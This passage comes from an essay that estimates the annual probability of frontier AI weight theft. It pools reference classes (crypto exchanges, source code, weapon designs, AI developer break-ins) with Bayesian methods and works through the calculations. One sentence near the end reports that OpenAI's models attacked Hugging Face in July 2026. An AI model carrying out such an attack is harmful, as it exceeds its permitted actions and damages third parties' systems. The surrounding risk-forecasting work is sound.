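The formula also shows how high p must be to meet Dean's standard. Suppose an attacker has reached the weights and needs 60 days to copy them. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 5%, the developer needs a p of at least 4.9% a day, about 50 times what Brown and colleagues assume. A developer can meet the standard with a lower p only if it stops most attackers before they reach the weights.

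An intruder who moves data faster shortens T but probably makes each day riskier. Treating p as constant also ignores this tradeoff, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge of their model.

A forecaster who is unsure about p should put each plausible value through the formula and then average the results, because averaging p first understates the chance of success. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's monitoring can't detect this kind of theft, so that p is zero, and a 50% chance that p is 1%. Using the average p of 0.5% gives a 188-day theft a 39% chance of success. The two values of p separately give 100% and 15%, which average to the correct figure of about 58%.

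## How to combine several reference classes into one prior

The reference classes of exchanges, software companies and defence contractors each yield a range for the annual chance of weight theft, and the class of AI developers yields a count of zero. A planner usually needs one number, or at least one distribution. Pooling means merging several estimates into one by a stated rule. For weight theft, preparing the estimates matters more than choosing the rule, though people argue a lot about which rule is best.

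### Adjust the rates first, then remove overlaps

Suppose four reference classes have theft rates of 20%, 5%, 30% and 1% a year. These rates are invented, and the next few pages use them as an example. Their unweighted average is 14%.

Now suppose the forecaster has good reason to think that the 30% class overstates the risk to AI developers by a factor of three. Correcting it to 10% brings the average down to 9%. Leaving the rate at 30% and halving the class's weight instead gives 11.7%, but this is worse because it only shrinks the influence of a known error. Weights should reflect the doubt that remains after correction. A forecaster who lowers the rate for exchanges because keys are small, and then also gives exchanges a low weight for that reason, has corrected for the same mismatch twice.

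Overlapping classes cause a different error. If the 30% class appears twice under two names, the average of the five entries is 17.2%. In the real records, Google is in both the class of 20 large technology companies and the class of AI developers, but this overlap covers only about five firm-years and hardly matters.

Shared guesses matter more. The ranges for source code and weapon designs and the estimate from break-ins at AI developers all assume that one intruder in ten could get a full copy of the weights. If that guess is wrong, all three are wrong, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Polls and markets also overlap with the records, because participants had heard of the famous thefts. A reasonable rule is to put each incident and each firm-year in only one class, and to give classes that share most of their cases a single combined weight.

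### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The simplest rule is a weighted average, which philosophers call linear pooling:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

The main alternative averages log-odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The forecaster takes the natural logarithm of each class's odds, averages the logarithms using the weights, and converts the result back into a probability.

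| Invented rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2500 | −1.386 |
| 5% | 0.0526 | −2.944 |
| 30% | 0.4286 | −0.847 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.595 |
| Average | | −2.443 |

Raising e to the power −2.443 gives odds of 0.087, which convert to a probability of 0.087/1.087, or about 8%. This is well below the plain average of 14% because a very low probability counts for much more on the log-odds scale. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example with a larger gap, where pooling 0.1% and 50% this way yields about 3%. The plain average would be 25%.

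The right rule depends on what the numbers represent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average when one of several models is roughly correct and nobody knows which. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* interprets log-odds pooling as averaging the experts' evidence, and notes that it has done very well on real forecasts. But in a typical forecasting contest, each person answers the same question after considering everything they know. An adjusted rate from cryptocurrency exchanges, by contrast, is closer to a conditional claim about the annual chance of theft if AI developers resemble exchanges. The classes are therefore rival models, and the plain average suits them better.

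Log-odds pooling also fails when any class has a rate of zero. Zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so a forecaster who entered the AI developers' record as 0% would get a pooled probability of zero, whatever the rates in the other classes.

The plain average can mislead too. A reader of the essay that defends it gave the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. If nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, the average is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying. A single class with an absurdly high rate can inflate an estimate of weight theft in the same way, which is one more reason to correct the rates before averaging them.

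With log-odds pooling, the pooled chances of theft by outsiders, theft by insiders and no theft may not add up to 100%. Linear pooling with fixed pooling weights can give a different result depending on whether the forecaster pools before or after taking in new evidence. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can avoid both problems.

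Both rules also assume that the estimates are alternatives whose evidence shouldn't be added together. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a case where it should be. Two experts start at 50%, each finds independent evidence, and each moves to 25%. Someone who learned of both findings should go down to 10%, lower than either expert. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* describes a similar loss of evidence for two people who toss the same coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in a different 100. If they pool their full distributions for the coin's bias geometrically, which is closely related to averaging log-odds, they get the same result as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together they saw 100 in 200. The pooled distribution is centred correctly but is less confident than it should be. Some loss of confidence is reasonable for theft records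 that share attackers and guesses, because their evidence isn't fully independent.

### Updating on ten years without a known theft

If the four invented rates are rival hypotheses, new evidence can shift the weights between them. *Opinion Pooling*, by Elkin and Pettigrew, gives the example of two equally expert racegoers, one who thought it very likely that a certain horse won yesterday and one who thought it very unlikely. If both learn that the horse won, the first deserves more weight from then on. The paper cites a theorem by Howard Raiffa under which each new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis.

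Suppose the evidence is ten developer-years without a known theft. If every theft would become known, the probability of this record is (1 − p)¹⁰, where p is the theft rate per developer-year. If only a fraction d of thefts become known, the rate of known thefts is dp, and the probability is (1 − dp)¹⁰. The table shows both cases, starting from equal weights of 25%.

| Rate | Chance of a clean record, all thefts known | New weight | Chance of a clean record, 30% known | New weight |
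|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.7% | 6.6% | 53.9% | 19.5% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 36.5% | 86.0% | 31.2% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 38.9% | 14.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 55.2% | 97.0% | 35.2% |

Since the old weights were equal, each new weight is the chance in that row divided by the column's total. The totals are 163.9% and 275.8%, so if all thefts become known, the 20% hypothesis gets a new weight of 10.7/163.9, or 6.6%.

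The last step is to average the rates with their new weights. With full disclosure, the average is 0.066 × 20% + 0.365 × 5% + 0.017 × 30% + 0.552 × 1%, or about 4.2%. With 30% disclosure, the average is 0.195 × 20% + 0.312 × 5% + 0.141 × 30% + 0.352 × 1%, or about 10.1%.

So the same clean record cuts the estimate from 14% to 4.2% if nobody can hide a theft, but only to 10.1% if most thefts stay hidden. At 10% disclosure, the estimate would be 12.6%, and the record would provide almost no reassurance. In this example, the starting weights matter somewhat less than the disclosure rate. With disclosure at 30%, doubling the starting weight of the 30% class gives an estimate of 12.5%, and doubling that of the 1% class gives 7.7%.

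### Weighting cases by similarity

The methods so far give each class a single weight. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, weight each past case separately. Their example is a doctor who has records of many patients, none quite like the new one. The doctor counts each past patient in proportion to how similar they are to the new one:

p = (sum of the similarities of the cases where the event happened) / (sum of the similarities of all the cases).

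The formula gives the ordinary frequency in the broadest class if every case is equally similar, and the frequency in the narrowest class if only identical cases count. It also allows for anything between these extremes, whereas Reichenbach's advice requires choosing one class.

For weight theft, the cases are firm-years. The uncorrected counts are 3 thefts in 39 firm-years for exchanges, 5 in 100 for source code, 2 in 120 for defence contractors and none in 19 for AI developers. If a firm-year at an AI developer counts fully and any other counts half, the estimated probability of theft per firm-year is (0.5 × 10)/(0.5 × 259 + 19), or 3.4%. If the others count only a tenth, it is 2.2%.

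Billot and colleagues derive the formula from two conditions. The order of the cases must make no difference, and merging two databases must give a probability between those that each would give alone. With a single past case, the formula gives that case's outcome a probability of 100%, which they call extreme. A forecaster who used only AI developers would get a zero probability of theft for the same reason. Their theorem also needs at least three possible outcomes, so it doesn't cover a forecast where the only outcomes are theft and no theft, though they cite companion work that does.

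The bigger difficulty is setting the similarities. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler) proposes estimating them from the data, and *Empirical similarity* (2006) develops statistical tools for doing so. A hospital could use this method to find out whether age or heart condition matters more. No thefts of frontier weights are known, so nobody can test which other thefts predict them, and the similarities have to come from judgement. The formula also gives more influence to classes with more firm-years. At equal similarity, the contractors' record counts three times as much as the exchanges' record, although it is probably less complete.

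### Power priors and hierarchical models

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they want to use results from an old drug trial to help analyse a new one. A common tool is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data (the probability of those data at each possible value of the unknown rate) to a power a between 0 and 1:

power prior ∝ (likelihood of the old data)ᵃ × initial prior.

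At a = 1 the old data count as much as new data, and at a = 0 they don't count at all. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) explains that for values in between, an old trial with n₀ patients counts as roughly a × n₀ patients. It cites US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance that allows giving earlier data less weight than recent data. When there are several old sources, each can have its own value of a.

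If another reference class has y₀ thefts in n₀ firm-years, AI developers have y thefts in n developer-years, and the initial prior is too weak to matter, the estimated annual theft rate is (y + a·y₀)/(n + a·n₀). The exchanges had 3 thefts in 39 firm-years and the AI developers had none in 19, so the estimate is 5.2% at a = 1, 3.9% at a = 0.5 and 1.3% at a = 0.1.

This discount reduces the influence of the old data but doesn't correct them. If exchanges lose keys three times as often as AI developers would lose weights, no value of a corrects for that difference. The estimate at a = 0.1 is low because the empty record dominates it, and that record may be empty because thefts stay secret. Power priors are better suited to old trials of the same drug, where the two rates should be about equal, than to thefts of different things.

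How to choose a has been an open question since statisticians introduced the method, according to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026). One approach is to estimate a from the data. But *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Ibrahim, 2023) proves that, for a common family of models, the estimate shrinks to zero as the data grow if the old and new data differ at all, and doesn't converge to 1 even if they agree completely. With 19 developer-years and no thefts, there is too little data to estimate a reliably anyway.

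Hierarchical models let the classes inform one another. The forecaster assumes that each class has its own true rate, and that these rates all come from one common distribution with an average μ and a spread σ. The model estimates both from the classes together, then pulls each class's estimate towards the average. In the simplest version, working in log-odds, the estimate for a class is

B × (its own log-odds) + (1 − B) × μ, where B = σ²/(σ² + s²)

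and s is the statistical uncertainty in that class's own figure. Suppose a class has a rate of 8%, the common average is 2% and s is 0.5. If the classes differ a lot, with σ = 1, then B is 0.8 and the estimate is 6.1%. If they differ little, with σ = 0.3, then B is 0.26 and the estimate is 2.9%.

There is so little data on AI developers that a hierarchical model would give them an estimate close to the common average, with a wide margin of error. This is sensible, but it depends on σ, and four classes are far too few to estimate σ well. Chen and colleagues point out that the forecaster's prior assumptions about σ largely control how much the classes borrow from each other. The model also assumes that nobody knows in advance which classes should have higher rates. That is false for uncorrected rates, since there are good reasons to expect keys to be easier to steal than weights.

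Hierarchical models and power priors are related. *ANPP* (2024) cites work that derived a formula connecting the power prior's discount a to the variance between groups in a hierarchical model.

### The same calculation with the real records

We can apply the steps used for the invented rates to the four real records. We already have ranges, corrected for mismatches, for exchanges, source code and weapon designs. For break-ins at AI developers we have only a single estimate of about 2%, and allowing a factor of three either way gives roughly 0.7% to 6%.

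The estimate therefore uses the AI developers' record twice, despite the earlier warning about overlaps, because each use relies on different evidence. The 2% comes from how often intruders got in. The absence of known thefts did not affect that figure, so it can still serve as evidence for the update.

A range is harder to pool than a single rate. A simple solution is to split each class into three scenarios, with a quarter of its weight on the low end of its range, half on a middle value and a quarter on the high end. The middle value here is the rounded geometric mean of the two ends, because the ranges cover more than a factor of eight.

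| Class | Low | Middle | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 3.1% |
| Source code | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Weapon designs | 0.5% | 2.2% | 10% | 3.7% |
| Break-ins at AI developers | 0.7% | 2% | 6% | 2.7% |

With equal weights, the average of the four means is 2.8% per developer per year. Averaging their log-odds instead gives 2.7%, so the choice of pooling rule barely matters for these four means. It matters more for the 12 individual scenarios, where averaging the log-odds gives about 1.8%. That lower figure is a mistake if the scenarios are competing alternatives, because it discounts the high ones merely for being far from the rest.

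The next step is to update the 12 scenarios on 19 developer-years without a known theft. If a theft has a 30% chance of becoming known, the probability of that record is (1 − 0.3 × 0.02)¹⁹, or 89%, when the annual chance of theft per developer is 2%, and 56% when it is 10%. Reweighting all 12 scenarios by the probability of the record under each lowers the mean from 2.8% to 2.4%.

The fall is small because the record is about what one would expect. At 2.8% a year, 19 developer-years would produce about 0.5 thefts on average, and if 30% of thefts are disclosed, only about 0.16 would be known.

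The analyst can avoid the table by using pseudo-counts. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) describes how a prior can stand for imaginary past observations, which the analyst adds to the real ones. A prior of one theft in 35 developer-years has a mean of 2.9%. If 30% of thefts are disclosed, 19 developer-years with no reported theft count as about 5.7 with full disclosure. The updated estimate is 1/(35 + 5.7), or 2.5%, which is almost the same as the table's result.

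Perhaps none of the four classes is much like AI developers. A forecaster can allow for this by putting some weight on a vague prior. Chen and colleagues describe such mixtures for drug trials, where they protect against old data that turn out not to fit. Giving 10% of the weight to a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, raises the mean from 2.8% to 7.5% before the update, because a flat prior has a mean of 50%. But the clean record had only a 17% probability under the flat prior, compared with 86% under the four classes. Updating on that record therefore cuts the flat prior's weight to about 2%, and the estimate ends up at 2.7%.

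### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each of them matters.

| Input | Setting | Estimate per developer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Equal weights, full ranges, 30% disclosure | 2.4% |
| Weights | All on source code | 1.6% |
| Weights | All on weapon designs | 3.0% |
| Disclosure in the update | 100% | 1.8% |
| Disclosure in the update | 10% | 2.7% |
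| Position within the ranges | Every class at its low end | 0.5% |
| Position within the ranges | Every class at its high end | 7.0% |

The position within the ranges changes the estimate by a factor of about 15, whereas the weights and the disclosure probability each change it by less than a factor of two. The weights and the update mattered more in the invented example because the classes disagreed with each other, but in the real example each class is so uncertain that most of the disagreement is within classes.

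Where the estimate falls within a range depends mainly on the guess about how many intruders could take a complete copy of the model weights. Better evidence on that would improve the estimate more than refining the weight given to each reference class.

The table understates the importance of disclosure, however, because it changes the disclosure rate only in the update. The rate also helped set the upper ends of the ranges. A lower rate raises the estimate in both places, but it has the larger effect through the ranges, before they are pooled. The high estimate for source code is based on one state theft in three becoming public. If it were one in ten, as the Senate found among military transport contractors, the true state rate would be 20% instead of 6%, and the top of the source code range would rise from about 5% to nearly 12%.

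### Several developers over several years

The formula for n developer-years, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assumes that p is known, so the forecaster should apply it to each of the 12 scenarios and then average the results with the updated weights. Putting the average of 2.4% into the formula would be a mistake, as it was with the daily chance of detection.

| Developers | Years | Using 2.4% throughout | Averaging over the scenarios |
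|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 1 | 22% | 20% |
| 10 | 3 | 52% | 42% |

The two columns diverge because the same uncertainty about the theft rate applies to every developer. If the true rate is 0.5%, all ten are fairly safe, and if it is 10%, thieves will probably steal weights from several of them. Many of the thefts expected in the high-rate scenarios are second or third thefts, which don't raise the probability of at least one.

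For the chance that the public will learn of a theft, the formula uses d × p instead of p. If 30% of thefts are disclosed, the chance of at least one known theft from ten developers in three years is about 18%, less than half the chance of any theft.

Even with a known rate, thefts wouldn't be independent, because developers share software and cloud suppliers. Suppose half of each developer's 2.4% annual risk comes from events that hit all ten together. There are then eleven risks of 1.2% each, one for each developer and one shared by all. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.988¹¹, or about 12%, instead of the 22% it would be if thefts were independent. The chance that all ten lose their weights in the same year rises from almost zero to 1.2%. This difference matters to a government worried about every leading model leaking at once, though not to a single company buying insurance.

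A publicised theft can also make later thefts less likely, because other developers would look for the same weakness in their own systems. If the theft stayed secret, they would have no such warning, and the attacker would probably try the same method elsewhere.

### Rates change while the forecaster is counting

All of this assumes a constant theft rate, which AI itself may change. AI lets attackers run more operations and find flaws faster. It can also help defenders find the same flaws first and read logs they previously had no time to read. The new rate is roughly the old rate multiplied by the change in the number of attempts and by the change in the chance that each succeeds. If attempts triple and the chance of success halves, 2.4% becomes 3.6%.

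Over several years, the trend in the annual rate of theft matters more than the starting rate. At a constant 2.4% a year, a developer has a 7% chance of a theft within three years. If the rate grows by half each year, the chance is 11%, and if it falls by a third each year, it is 5%. We can't predict the trend from past thefts, since nearly all of those happened before AI did much hacking.

Tests of AI models may give an earlier signal. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Epoch AI concluded that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already indicated that frontier models were capable of such an attack. A forecaster could therefore raise the estimated number of attempts when benchmark scores jump, without waiting for thefts to appear. The size of the increase would be another guess, because benchmarks measure ability and provide little evidence of how often anyone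 will use it or how much defenders have improved in the same months.

Drift also makes old evidence less relevant. One remedy is to halve the weight of each developer-year for every two years of its age, a rate chosen only for illustration. The 19 developer-years then count as about nine, and the pooled estimate rises from 2.4% to 2.6%. However, this gives the most weight to the most recent years, when a theft is most likely to still be secret.

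### Whether the weights only dress up a guess

A sceptic could say that this arithmetic hides a guess, because somebody chose the classes, corrections, weights and disclosure probability, and different choices would have produced a different number. On this view, an expert who just says "about 3%" is more honest and no less accurate.

The sceptic is right that pooling adds no information. A guess about what intruders could copy is still a guess after pooling, and reporting the result as 2.43% overstates its precision. But an expert who says "about 3%" has also made assumptions about secrecy and about which thefts are relevant, and nobody else can see them. Ji makes this point about drug trials, where supposedly prior-free methods still depend on assumptions about effect sizes and event rates. Writing the prior down lets other people dispute, test and update it.

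In this case, writing it down helped show that the weights on the reference classes, which look like the most arbitrary part, matter little. Choosing between exchanges and weapon designs as the better comparison changes the estimate by less than a percentage point. People who disagree about that choice don't need to settle it, but a disagreement about how many intruders could take a full copy is worth resolving.

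A forecaster may still adjust the inputs until the result looks right. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance, asks companies to specify and justify the prior in the trial's protocol, and to address how it influences the results. A forecaster can similarly settle the weights and corrections, along with the choice of classes, before looking up any rates. For someone who has already seen the rates, equal weights are a reasonable default because they leave less room to steer the result.

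The sceptic's best point is that a forecaster who starts with a poor prior for weight theft will mostly keep it until a theft is confirmed. In a drug trial, by contrast, data from hundreds of patients will usually overwhelm a bad prior. If ten developers went another ten years without a known theft, and disclosure stayed at 30%, the estimate would fall only from 2.4% to 1.4%. A single confirmed theft next year would roughly double the current estimate, to 5%.
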